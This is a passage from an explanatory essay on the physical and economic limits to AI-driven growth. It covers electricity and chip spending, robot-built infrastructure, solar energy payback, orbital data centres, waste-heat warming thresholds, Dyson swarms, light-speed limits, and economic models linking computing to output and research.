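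At that share, tripling the price of electricity would raise the cost of OpenAI's computing by only about 9%. AI companies can therefore afford to outbid most other users, and high prices will not slow them much. They care more about how soon they can get the power, because expensive chips produce no revenue without it.

Money for chips could run short before power does. AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Leading developers have been increasing their computing fourfold a year. Epoch AI points out that once these developers use most of the world's AI chips, continuing at that rate would require the industry to more than double its spending every year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI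 had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### How fast could robots build power stations?

AI's electricity use can double in a year partly because it is a small share of the world total. The IEA expects world electricity use to grow 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, which is an increase of roughly 1,100 TWh in 2027. If AI's use kept doubling from about 160 TWh in 2025, it would grow by 1,280 TWh in 2029 alone. From then on, AI would have to take electricity from other users, or the total supply would have to grow much faster than it does now.

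Solar power shows how fast a large energy source can grow when humans build it. The energy think tank Ember reported that solar generation doubled in the three years to 2024, growing 26% a year to about 2,100 TWh. At that rate, it would reach nearly 27,000 TWh in 2035, almost as much electricity as the world used in 2025.

Researchers at Forethought have estimated how much faster construction could go once robots can do all physical work, including making more robots. They call this speedup an "industrial explosion". One estimate starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output were more factories and machines, the stock of buildings and equipment would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid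 robot would have to work to pay for its own construction, which is five months by a simple calculation and about a year after adjustments. Overall, the researchers think the first doublings in the real world would probably take a few years, not months or decades.

The manufacturing estimate is optimistic because the $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines, roads, ports and power stations that factories depend on. Doubling factories and all this infrastructure would take longer than doubling factories alone.

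Doubling times could also shorten with experience. Forethought's researchers expect the robot stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, and the first doubling takes a year, the stock would be 8 times larger after 3 years, 64 times larger after 4.5 years and 512 times larger after 5.25 years. They suggest that doubling times might eventually fall to weeks or days, because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This comparison is weak, since no animal makes anything like a chip factory. The estimate of about a year for the initial doubling time has much better support.

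### The energy needed to make solar panels

Making a solar panel takes energy, and the time the panel needs to generate that much is its energy payback time. For a complete solar installation it is typically around a year, less in sunny places. This limits how fast solar power could grow on its own energy:

g = (f / τ) × e^(−gd)

Here g is the continuous growth rate, f the share of solar output that goes into making more solar power, τ the payback time and d the delay between using the energy and switching on the new panels. With a delay of six months, yearly growth comes out as follows:

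| Share of output reinvested | Payback time of 1 year | Payback time of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 102% |
| 100% | 102% | 211% |

With today's panels, solar power could grow 30% a year by using about 30% of its output to make new panels, leaving the rest for other uses. Doubling every year would take all of its output and leave none for computing. For now, panel factories can also use power from the rest of the grid, so this limit would start to matter only once solar supplied most of the world's energy.

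The same limit applies to Binder's design for a solar power system that could double in weeks. Even with no delays and all its energy used to build more capacity, its doubling time can't be shorter than 0.69 times its energy payback time. Doubling in four weeks would require an energy payback time of under six weeks, roughly a ninth of today's.

Materials could also limit how fast solar panel production grows. Silicon, glass and aluminium come from abundant elements, but panel makers already use roughly a fifth of the world's silver supply. If their output grew 26% a year and each panel needed as much silver as now, they would need all of today's supply within about seven years. Copper can replace most of the silver, and manufacturers have started switching. Forethought's researchers note that shortages of particular resources have never capped world output in the past, because people found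 substitutes or better ways to mine. That is reasonable evidence about the long run, but finding a substitute or opening a mine can take years, which matters a lot if the economy could otherwise double every year.

Land is a smaller problem. Solar panels in a sunny place produce about 45 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying 100 gigawatts around the clock would take about 2,200 square kilometres of panels and perhaps 5,000 square kilometres of land in total, or 0.05% of the United States. Storage is harder, because the batteries now in use typically run down after a few hours. Even if robots could build solar farms quickly, permits could still delay construction as long as people have to approve them.

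### Data centres in orbit

In the right orbit, solar panels are almost always in sunlight. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* puts the panels for a 5-gigawatt data centre in space at about 4 by 4 kilometres. That works out at 310 watts per square metre, about seven times what the same panels would average on the ground. The data centre would also need no grid connection or land.

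The tests so far have been very small. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100, which ran small language models in orbit. Five gigawatts is about seven million times the power of that chip. Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

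Launch is the main expense of putting a data centre in orbit. Suppose the panels, radiators and computers together weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would be light for a satellite. A 5-gigawatt data centre would then weigh 50,000 tonnes. At about $1,500 a kilogram, roughly the lowest price in recent years, launching it would cost $75 billion. On the ground, its electricity would cost about $16 billion over five years, a reasonable working life for the chips. Launch prices would have to fall below about $330 a kilogram for the saving on electricity to cover the launch, and that ignores the price of the panels and the difficulty of repairs. Google estimated in 2025 that the break-even price was near $200 a kilogram and that launch prices might fall that far in the mid-2030s.

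Electricity makes up so little of the cost of computing that cheap solar power is a weak reason to put data centres in orbit. Speed would be a better reason if waits for power on the ground grew long enough. But the world's rockets currently lift only a few thousand tonnes a year, so launching one 5-gigawatt data centre would use all of that capacity for more than a decade. Space could add to AI's power supply quickly only after a very large expansion in rocket building.

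## How much energy could computing use on Earth and in space?

Heat limits how much energy computing could use on Earth. Data centres could use roughly 10,000 times as much electricity as they do now before their heat warmed the climate as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide would. In space, the limit is the Sun's whole output, about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Fast exponential growth would still reach either limit within decades or a few centuries. Expanding to other stars could not sustain exponential growth, because the speed of light limits how fast computing could reach them.

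### The energy available on Earth

The world uses about 633 exajoules (633 × 10^18 joules) of energy a year, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, or an average of 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). Data centres use less than 0.3% of this. The Earth receives about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year, or 174,000 terawatts, which is nearly 9,000 times what people use.

People could capture only part of that. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy subtracts the 30% that the Earth reflects and assumes that solar panels cover all the land (28% of the globe) and turn 20% of the light into electricity. They would produce about 7,000 terawatts, 350 times today's energy use, but would leave no land for anything else. Panels on a tenth of the land would supply 700 terawatts, more than 12,000 times what data centres use.

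Nuclear fusion could in principle supply much more. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel, holds 15.8 trillion exajoules. That would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. Getting rid of the heat is the main difficulty with fusion on a very large scale.

### How waste heat warms the planet

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If people release extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates that much more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature.

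Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from this balance:

warming = T × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

Here T is the Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), Q is the heat people release per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects (0.3). The 4 is there because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches the sunlight.

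Today's energy use adds 0.04 watts of heat per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have emitted add 2.7, almost 70 times as much, so waste heat hardly matters to the global climate yet. A hundredfold increase in energy use, supplied by fusion or fission, would add about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The formula gives 1.2 degrees of warming for this increase. Actual warming would probably be nearer 3 degrees, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour.

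Power stations release heat, and so do the computers they supply. A typical coal plant gives off two units of heat for each unit of electricity, and nuclear plants do no better, according to *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025). Running a data centre on nuclear power therefore releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses. If people accepted 4 watts of extra heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, they could generate about 670 terawatts of nuclear electricity, or 12,000 times what data centres use today.

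### Does solar power avoid the problem?

Zhu and Zhu call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect energy that was already arriving. For solar power, that is mostly right. But panels are darker than most ground, so they absorb some sunlight that would otherwise have bounced back into space. Balbi and Lingam calculate the extra heat as

extra heat = power × (A − B) / (1 − B)

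where B is the share of light the panels reflect. For perfectly black panels, the extra heat is 30% of the power, compared with 100% or more for nuclear energy and fossil fuels.

They call this a lower bound because it assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power. Real panels convert about a fifth, and the extra heat then depends heavily on the ground they cover. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light. On desert sand that reflects 35%, every 100 units of sunlight give 20 units of electricity and 25 units of extra heat. On dark ground that reflects 15%, the same sunlight gives the same electricity but only 5 units of extra heat. Solar power therefore adds roughly 0.25 to 1.25 units of heat per unit of electricity, which is well below the 3 units from a nuclear plant but not always close to zero.

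People could never use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and still live here, because covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 degrees, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula.

### Four centuries at the historical growth rate

Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, extrapolates energy use growing at 2.3% a year, which is close to the historical rate and amounts to a tenfold increase each century. At that rate, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years, and waste heat would raise the surface to the boiling point of water at about the same time. Murphy uses the extrapolation to show that growth at the historical rate has to stop, not as a forecast.

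Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, checked Murphy's result against detailed climate models. The oceans would be lost well before the temperature in Murphy's simple formula reaches 100 °C, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat and evaporates more water. In the models, this "runaway greenhouse" begins once the planet absorbs between 10% and 21% more energy than now. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach that point in about 300 years, so Murphy's estimate had the right order of magnitude. But Abbot and Malani found that modest changes in assumptions about population and productivity could postpone the limit for more than a thousand years.

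Curtis and Lugauer include waste heat in a model of economic growth. In their main case, waste heat reduces output by less than 1% in 2100 but by 98% in 2500. The model almost certainly predicts these losses too early. In their simulations, waste heat alone warms the Earth by 1 to 2 degrees by 2100, with energy use growing about 1.5% a year. At that rate, waste heat would only triple by 2100, to about 0.13 watts per square metre, which would cause 0.04 degrees of warming by Balbi and Lingam's formula.

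### Nachtrieb and Smith's five limits

Nachtrieb and Smith apply the formula for reaching a ceiling at constant growth to five limits. They write it as t = k / r, where r is the growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the headroom. (For fuel, k depends on total consumption over time instead.) Their k values for 15% growth give these times:

| Limit | k | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 61 |
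| Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C ("Kelvin limit") | 10.0 | 67 |
| Fuel runs out, including the oceans' deuterium | 22.0 | 147 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output ("Dyson limit") | 30.6 | 204 |
| Growth requires expanding faster than light ("Asimov limit") | 35.5 | 237 |

The boiling result is essentially Murphy's calculation with a faster growth rate. Dividing the same k of 10 by Murphy's rate of 2.3% gives 435 years. The table also shows that fusion fuel is not the constraint, since the oceans would boil 80 years before their deuterium ran out.

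### Would the Earth boil in 67 years?

Nachtrieb and Smith get 67 years by taking the 15% rate at which data centres' electricity use has been growing and applying it to all 633 exajoules of the world's energy use. That total includes the fuel for cars, steelworks and home heating, and AI is no reason to expect the use of that fuel to grow as fast.

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and about 0.24% of its total energy. Nachtrieb and Smith give the 1.5% as AI's share, but it covers all data centres. At 15% annual growth, data centres would need 40 years to use as much energy as the whole world uses now. Starting the calculation from data centres' energy use instead of the world's therefore moves the boiling date from 67 years to about 107.

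Nachtrieb and Smith's computer simulation avoids this mistake by assuming that AI's energy use grows 15% a year and all other energy use grows 2%. But the simulation leaves out heat. In it, deuterium is still being burned until about 2200, some 70 years after the Earth's surface would have boiled.

Boiling is also far too late a point at which to start worrying. As *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, points out, people could not live on the Earth long before it got that hot. Balbi and Lingam use 6 degrees of warming as their first danger point, because one modelling study found that a rapid rise of that size could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Here is when 15% growth would reach each threshold, counting one joule of heat per joule used:

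| Threshold | Energy use needed (terawatts) | Years, starting from all energy use | Years, starting from data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect as doubling carbon dioxide | 2,000 | 31 | 71 |
| 6 degrees of warming | 10,000 | 42 | 82 |
| Runaway greenhouse | 12,000–25,000 | 43–48 | 83–88 |
| Boiling, by Nachtrieb and Smith's formula | 430,000 | 67 | 107 |

The 6-degree row uses the formula without feedbacks, so the real date would be earlier. With nuclear power, every date in the last column would be about seven years earlier because of the heat from the power stations.

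Reflecting more sunlight would help for a while, and Balbi and Lingam mention doing so by spraying particles into the air or putting sunshades in space. But even blocking all sunlight would raise the amount of heat people could release before a runaway greenhouse effect about elevenfold at most, and 15% growth would use that up in 16 years.

If AI's electricity use doubled every year, as the power supply for AI chips roughly did in 2025, then within about 17 years its heat would warm the Earth as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would. AI would by then be using 100 times as much energy as the whole world does today, and the power stations to supply it would have to be built in that time.

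### Four ways to live with a heat limit

Zhu and Zhu consider how a society might manage its heat as AI spreads. They write the total as

total heat = today's heat − heat that AI saves + heat that AI produces

AI saves heat by making the rest of the economy less wasteful. Their example is shipping. Finding better routes for the world's 40,000 large cargo ships might take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They expect the savings to be larger than AI's own heat at first. Once AI manages several times as much production as people do today, its own heat would take over. They describe four paths:

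| Path | What society does | Total heat |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | Grows without AI | Rises until it passes the Earth's limit |
| Centrist | Spends all the heat AI saves on more AI and more output | Dips, then returns to about today's level |
| Environmentalist | Keeps much of the saving | Stays below today's level |
| Accelerationist | Spends the saving and nearly all the remaining room | Rises almost to the limit |

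Zhu and Zhu favour the centrist path. They think the accelerationist path would leave no margin for surprises, such as a severe solar storm or an unexpected change in the climate. They also think the environmentalist path would leave humanity too weak to deal with pandemics or asteroid impacts.

Their graphs have no numbers for the limit or the savings, and adding them weakens the case for the centrist path. Keeping heat at today's level would limit all human energy use to about 20 terawatts, but energy use could grow a hundredfold before its heat warmed the planet as much as doubling carbon dioxide would. The savings are small compared with that possible growth, since even if AI eliminated all other energy use, that would free only 20 terawatts. A safety margin makes sense because climates can change abruptly, but for now cutting greenhouse gases would do far more to create one than limiting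 heat would.

### Getting rid of heat in space

Moving computers off the Earth would remove the planet's heat limit, since they would no longer warm the air or the oceans. Abbot and Malani note that moving power generation or industry would be enough, even if people stayed on Earth. Zhu and Zhu warn that cooling computers in space is not easy, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away and all of it has to leave as radiation.

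A 5-gigawatt data centre in space would need about 5.4 square kilometres of flat radiator at 27 °C, a third of the area of its solar panels. At that temperature, a radiator emits about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides. Emission rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so colder radiators would have to be far larger, which is a good reason to run computers in space warm.

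Zhu and Zhu also point out that rockets heat the Earth, so an orbital data centre has to run for some time before it saves more heat than its launch released. That probably takes only a couple of months. A large rocket might burn 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, which releases about 5 × 10^8 joules per kilogram lifted. If the data centre weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt, it takes about 58 days to use as much energy as its launch released.

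### The whole output of the Sun

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by their energy use. Type I uses the energy available on its planet, Type II the output of its star and Type III the output of its galaxy. A later formula turns these types into a continuous scale:

K = log10(power in watts / 10^6) / 10

Humanity is at 0.73 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of how much power a civilization uses. Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would put it at 1.12, and using the Sun's whole output would put it at about 2.06.

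Balbi and Lingam estimate that energy use on an Earth-like planet could reach at most 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, or roughly 300 to 1,000 terawatts, before the planet became uninhabitable. This range seems to come from an arithmetic slip. Their formula multiplies the planet's surface area by the difference in sunlight between the hot and cold edges of the zone where liquid water can exist. For the Sun that difference is about 950 watts per square metre, which gives a limit of 1.17. The formula gives their published range only if the difference is entered as a multiple of the sunlight Earth receives, without converting it to watts per square metre. At the Earth's current distance from the Sun, the runaway greenhouse effect limits energy use to just over 1 on the scale.

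The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, 19 trillion times what humanity uses. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation might surround its star with collectors to capture all its energy, an idea now called a Dyson sphere. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) explains that the Sun's gravity would buckle a solid shell unless its material were about a billion times stiffer than the stiffest known. A shell would also drift off centre, because gravity would not hold it in place. A swarm of separate satellites in orbit would avoid both problems. At one kilogram per square metre, a swarm with the area of a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take 2.8 × 10^23 kilograms of material, slightly less than the mass of Mercury.

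Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, works out how much computing such a swarm could do at the Landauer limit:

bits erased per second = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T / T_Sun)

L is the Sun's output, T is the temperature of the radiators, and T_Sun is the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvin. The last factor is the largest share of sunlight that any machine can turn into useful work. The 4/3 appears because radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same amount of heat flowing into surroundings at a fixed temperature.

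At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the radiators would settle at about 394 kelvin, or 120 °C, and the swarm could erase 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second. If it used ordinary logic that erases 340 bits per 8-bit operation, it could perform about 4 × 10^44 FLOP/s, or 4 × 10^22 times the rate of the world's AI chips in 2025.

A larger sphere would be cooler and could erase more bits with the same sunlight. But halving the temperature takes 16 times the area, so doubling the material adds only about 20% to the computing. Wright also considers "Matrioshka brains", nested shells that each run on the waste heat of the one inside, and finds that at the Landauer limit they compute no more than a single outer shell.

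### Why the speed of light ends exponential growth

Using more energy than the Sun puts out would require other stars. In Murphy's extrapolation, energy use growing 2.3% a year would reach the Sun's whole output in 1,300 years and the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. He points out that expanding across the galaxy that fast is impossible, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross it.

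A civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light c would fill a sphere of radius ct after t years. If stars are spread evenly, the energy within its reach is

energy = (energy per unit of volume) × (4/3) × π × (ct)³

The energy supply would grow with the cube of time, so its annual growth rate would be 3/t, where t is the number of years of expansion. That is 3% after 100 years and 0.3% after 1,000 years. Anything that grows at a constant rate, however low, must eventually exceed the supply.

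Nachtrieb and Smith's Asimov limit is reached when continued growth would require the sphere's edge to move faster than light. At an annual growth rate r, this happens at a radius of 3/r light years, which is 100 light years at 3% growth and 20 at 15%. By their figures, a sphere with a radius of 20 light years contains about 130 times the Sun's output, enough for 33 more years of 15% growth after the Sun's output is fully used.

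In practice, expanding from the Sun to a second star would be the hardest step. Energy use growing 15% a year doubles in less than five years, and the nearest Sun-like star is more than four light years away, so ships would have to leave well before the extra energy was needed. Even if ships left today in every direction at the speed of light and captured the full output of each star on arrival, energy use growing at that rate would exceed the supply in about 290 years.

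## How does more computing become more output and more ideas?

Most economic models of advanced AI predict that output will grow about as fast as computing, or somewhat faster if computers also do research. Most of them also put no limit on computing or energy. Adding a limit to the simplest model ends exponential growth almost at once. For example, growth of 26% a year drops to 6% when computing stops growing, and to 3% five years later. After that, output keeps rising slowly as long as people think research is worth the computing it uses.

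### Work that people or computers can do

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of tasks. People or computers can do each one:

work done on a task = people's work + (computing used / α)

Here α is the amount of computing needed to do as much of the task as one person. Better software lowers α. α is infinite for a task that no computer can do. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every task with a finite amount of computing. Even with AGI, people might still do some tasks, because the computing needed could cost more than their labor.

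Physical work also takes machines and energy. To account for this, he lets Q, his symbol for computing, stand for computing and energy together where necessary, so an energy shortage would appear in the model as a shortage of Q. He gives a high α to jobs that seem to need a human touch, such as therapy, because he thinks enough computing could make up for whatever the machine lacks.

Some tasks are bottlenecks, so output can't grow indefinitely unless the amount of this work also grows or its value rises without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy and doing science. Other work is supplementary, so the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of it. He suggests hospitality, the arts, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

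With AGI and ever more computing, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. If one were left to people, the amount of that work done would stay fixed while everything else grew, so its value would rise until it was worth using computers to do it.

### Why output ends up proportional to computing

An example shows how much the last bottleneck matters. Suppose output is the square root of the product of the work done on two tasks, both of which are bottlenecks. There are 100 people and Q units of computing. Matching one person takes 1 unit of computing at task 1 and 4 units at task 2. If computers can do only task 1, all the people do task 2, and output is √(Q × 100). If computers can do both, it is still best for all the people to do task 2, where each saves 4 units of computing. That gives the equivalent of Q + 400 units of computing to divide between the tasks, and output is (Q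 + 400)/4.

| Computing (Q) | Output if computers can do only task 1 | Output if computers can do both |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 316 | 350 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| 100,000 | 3,162 | 25,100 |

Before full automation, ten times as much computing gives about three times as much output. Afterwards it gives nearly ten times as much. Restrepo proves that the same thing happens for any production process in which doubling every input doubles output:

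Y = A × (Q + human work in computing units) + N

Y is output, A is the output from one unit of computing, and Q is the amount of computing. Human work is measured by the computing needed to replace it. N is what people produce in supplementary tasks that aren't worth automating. N has a maximum because firms would automate this work if it were worth more than the computing needed to replace the people doing it. Only Q can grow without limit, so output eventually grows at the same rate as computing.

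People still earn wages, equal to the value of the computing their work saves. In the example, these wages total 100, compared with 50 if there were no computers. But they are only 4% of output when Q is 10,000, and 0.4% when Q is 100,000.

### How much computing would this take?

Output tracks computing only once computers do much more work than people. At Restrepo's range of 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, 8 billion people equal 8 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP/s. That is 8,000 to 800,000 times what the world's AI chips could do in 2025. If AI computing kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would match the total for human brains in 8 to 12 years. Software that used computing more efficiently than the brain would make that happen sooner.

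Restrepo assumes that computing grows without bound. As support, he cites the rise in the world's computing capacity from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s between 1980 and 2007, about 29% a year. He takes his long-run figure of 10^54 FLOP/s from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

A swarm of collectors around the Sun could erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second at the Landauer limit. Reaching 10^54 FLOP/s would take nearly 8 million Suns, even if each operation erased only one bit. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for the density of starlight imply that a sphere containing that many Suns would have a radius of nearly 800 light years. If computing grew 30% a year, it would need all of them within about 290 years, so growth would have to slow long before then unless most of the computing was reversible.

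His results don't need anything like 10^54, though. He says computing only has to become "sufficiently large", which is true of the formula for output. But the claim that output keeps growing requires computing to keep growing too.

### From computing to ideas

So far technology has stayed the same. Restrepo adds it as a multiplier, Z, on everything the economy produces. An idea production function, which is an equation for how fast research improves technology, determines how Z changes:

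growth rate of Z = Z^(−β) × research

The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find. The more advanced technology is, the more research it takes to improve it by another 1%. Like other work, research is made up of tasks, so once computers can do all of them, the amount of research grows as fast as computing.

For Z to grow at a steady rate, research has to grow just fast enough to offset the shrinking Z^(−β). This means it must grow β times as fast as Z. Writing g for a growth rate, technology therefore grows at g_Q/β. Output grows with both computing and technology:

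g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

The usual estimate of 1/β is 0.32, which Erdil and Besiroglu take from work on the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It means that doubling research eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%. If computing grows 20% a year, technology then grows 6.4% and output about 26%. (These are continuous rates. In ordinary yearly rates, explosive growth of 30% a year would require computing to grow about 22% a year.)

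Research by computers therefore adds about a third to the growth rate. Restrepo stresses that this doesn't lead to runaway growth, which would require the growth of computing to keep speeding up. The 0.32 is the least certain number here, because it comes from research done by people in an economy where computers did little of the work.

### What happens if computing stops growing?

The same equation shows what a limit on computing would do. Suppose computing reaches a ceiling and a fixed share of it goes on being used for research, so that the amount of research is a constant, R. The equation becomes

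dZ/dt = R × Z^(1−β), which gives Z^β = Z(0)^β + βRt

Z^β rises by the same amount every year, so technology keeps improving, but ever more slowly. In the long run Z grows in proportion to time raised to the power of 0.32, and ten times as long gives only about twice the technology. If computing had been growing 20% a year before it hit the ceiling, the economy would develop like this:

| Years after computing stops growing | Growth of output per year | Output, compared with when computing stopped |
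|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 1 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.1% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 5.5 |

Output has no maximum here, so a cap on computing ends exponential growth without capping the size of the economy. This makes little practical difference, because the thousand years after the cap would add only as much growth as the six and a half years before it.

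Even this slow growth depends on people continuing to devote a fixed share of computing to research. Restrepo derives the share that would be best for society when computing grows steadily. If computing grows 20% a year, the discount rate is 2% a year, and an extra 1% of consumption is assumed to be worth the same at any income, the best share is about 23%. If computing doesn't grow, his formula gives a share of zero.

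Using all computing for research for a year would mean giving up a year's output. If this raised technology by 2%, output would be 2% higher in every later year, which at a 2% discount rate just makes up for the year's output lost. Once research achieves less than that, it isn't worth doing. In the example, technology would improve about 2.3-fold between the cap and the end of research. Output would rise more, roughly tripling, because the computing used for research could go back to production. A more patient society would continue research for longer, but even at a discount rate of 0.1%, technology would rise only about sixfold. If people gave up research once it stopped being worthwhile, a cap on computing would therefore cap output as well.

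### What if the economy has to buy its computing?

Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. Other models account for its cost by having the economy spend part of its output on computers.

The earliest detailed one is from 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumes that the price of computers halves every two years whatever happens in the rest of the economy. Before computers can replace people, his economy grows 4.3% a year. Afterwards it grows 45%, according to this formula:

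growth of output = (growth of technology + 0.27 × rate at which computers get cheaper) / 0.23

He uses a 1% growth rate for technology, and halving every two years is a continuous rate of 35% a year. The 0.27 measures how much computers contribute to production once they also do human work.

Hanson's model has no limit on chips or energy. If a limit on chips stopped computers from getting cheaper, the second term would vanish and growth would fall to 1%/0.23, or 4.3%, the economy's growth rate before machine intelligence.

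Erdil and Besiroglu reach a very different result with a similar model. Their economy buys "digital workers" at a constant price, technology doesn't improve at all, and output can still grow more than 30% a year. This happens if

cost of a digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, they estimate that a digital worker costs about $15,000, and a saving rate of 20% is enough. At 10^16 FLOP/s the worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. With a saving rate of 20%, it would grow only 6% a year. They think cheaper chips would close this gap, since the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, which makes it ten times cheaper in a little over eight.

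If chips reached an efficiency limit in this model, the cost of a digital worker would stop falling, and growth would continue but settle at a constant rate. The two models differ because of returns to scale, which is how much output rises when the economy doubles everything it can buy more of. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that doubling workers and machines doubles output, so the economy can grow by building more of the same. Under Hanson's deliberately cautious assumption, doubling the machines raises output by only about 70%, so the economy needs machines to keep getting cheaper if it is to keep growing.

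Which version is right depends on whether production needs an input that the economy can't make more of. A fixed supply of energy or land would put the real economy closer to Hanson's version.

### When would growth keep accelerating?

Growth can speed up without limit if the economy can buy both digital workers and research. More output pays for more of both, which produces more output. Erdil and Besiroglu find that this happens when

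λ/φ + β > 1

Their β measures returns to scale, unlike Restrepo's. Without any improvement in technology, doubling everything the economy can accumulate multiplies output by 2^β. The return to research, λ/φ, is 0.32 and plays the same role as 1/β in Restrepo's model. Growth therefore accelerates if returns to scale are above 0.68.

If β is 1, ten times as much capital and research eventually gives 21 times as much output (10^1.32). The economy can then afford more than ten times as much investment, so the next tenfold increase comes sooner. If β is 0.5, ten times the inputs give only 6.6 times the output, and each tenfold increase takes longer than the last.

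A limit on computing could turn accelerating growth into slowing growth. The same paper uses an exponent of 0.7 for labour, which in a fully automated economy means digital workers. If their number hit a ceiling, only the other capital could still grow, and its exponent is 0.3. The sum would fall from 1.32 to 0.62, and growth would slow down.

Erdil and Besiroglu don't put such a ceiling in their equations, but they argue separately that it's too far away to matter this century. They think 10^40 FLOP a year is physically feasible on Earth, enough to run 10^17 virtual workers, or more than ten million for every person alive. That much computing would require very efficient chips. At the 8-bit limit for ordinary CMOS transistors, it would use more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At the Landauer limit for ordinary logic, it would use about 320 terawatts, 16 times the world's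 present energy use.

They are more worried about energy and land as ordinary scarce inputs. They estimate that both would allow output to grow at least a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. They say this would permit explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less (strictly, about 18), and judge it "unlikely" that such inputs would prevent it.

### Weak links

All of this assumes that computers can do nearly everything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones study an economy that approaches full automation but never reaches it. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, meaning that the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one input replaces another) is below 1. Output then depends heavily on the tasks the economy does worst, which here are the ones people still do.

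In their model, the economy can grow at a steady rate for ever if it automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Automated goods become so cheap that they never dominate spending. In one simulation, people still earn about two-thirds of all income even as the share of tasks they do shrinks towards zero. Similarly, research steps that remain hard to automate can prevent runaway growth in ideas.

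But steady growth depends on automation being gradual. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of production function to calculate how far output could rise if computers did the automated tasks in practically unlimited amounts and people moved to the remaining ones. With an elasticity of one half, output could still rise 100-fold if a tenth of tasks were left to people. Even with a quarter of tasks left and an elasticity of one third, it could rise eightfold, which would be explosive growth if it happened within eight years.

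They admit that this result depends heavily on the "practically unlimited" assumption. If AI added only nine times as much work as people now do, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. They also estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. So the weak-link models also require a lot of computing, although neither paper includes a limit on it.

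### A model with physical limits in it

Epoch AI's *GATE* is the only one of these models that includes physical limits in its equations. Its simulated economy divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on chips and software. Computing automates tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing.

Chip research follows an idea production function like Restrepo's, but with much higher returns. By default, doubling spending on chip research eventually makes chips about 3.5 times better, compared with the 25% improvement in technology from doubling research in the whole economy. The growth rate also slows as chips approach a maximum:

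actual growth = unrestricted growth × (orders of magnitude left / orders of magnitude left at the start)

By default, computing performance starts at 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar of hardware and ends at 10^23. Covering the first half of those five orders of magnitude would take 17 years if chips steadily became 40% more cost-effective each year, but slowing improvement extends that to about 24 years.

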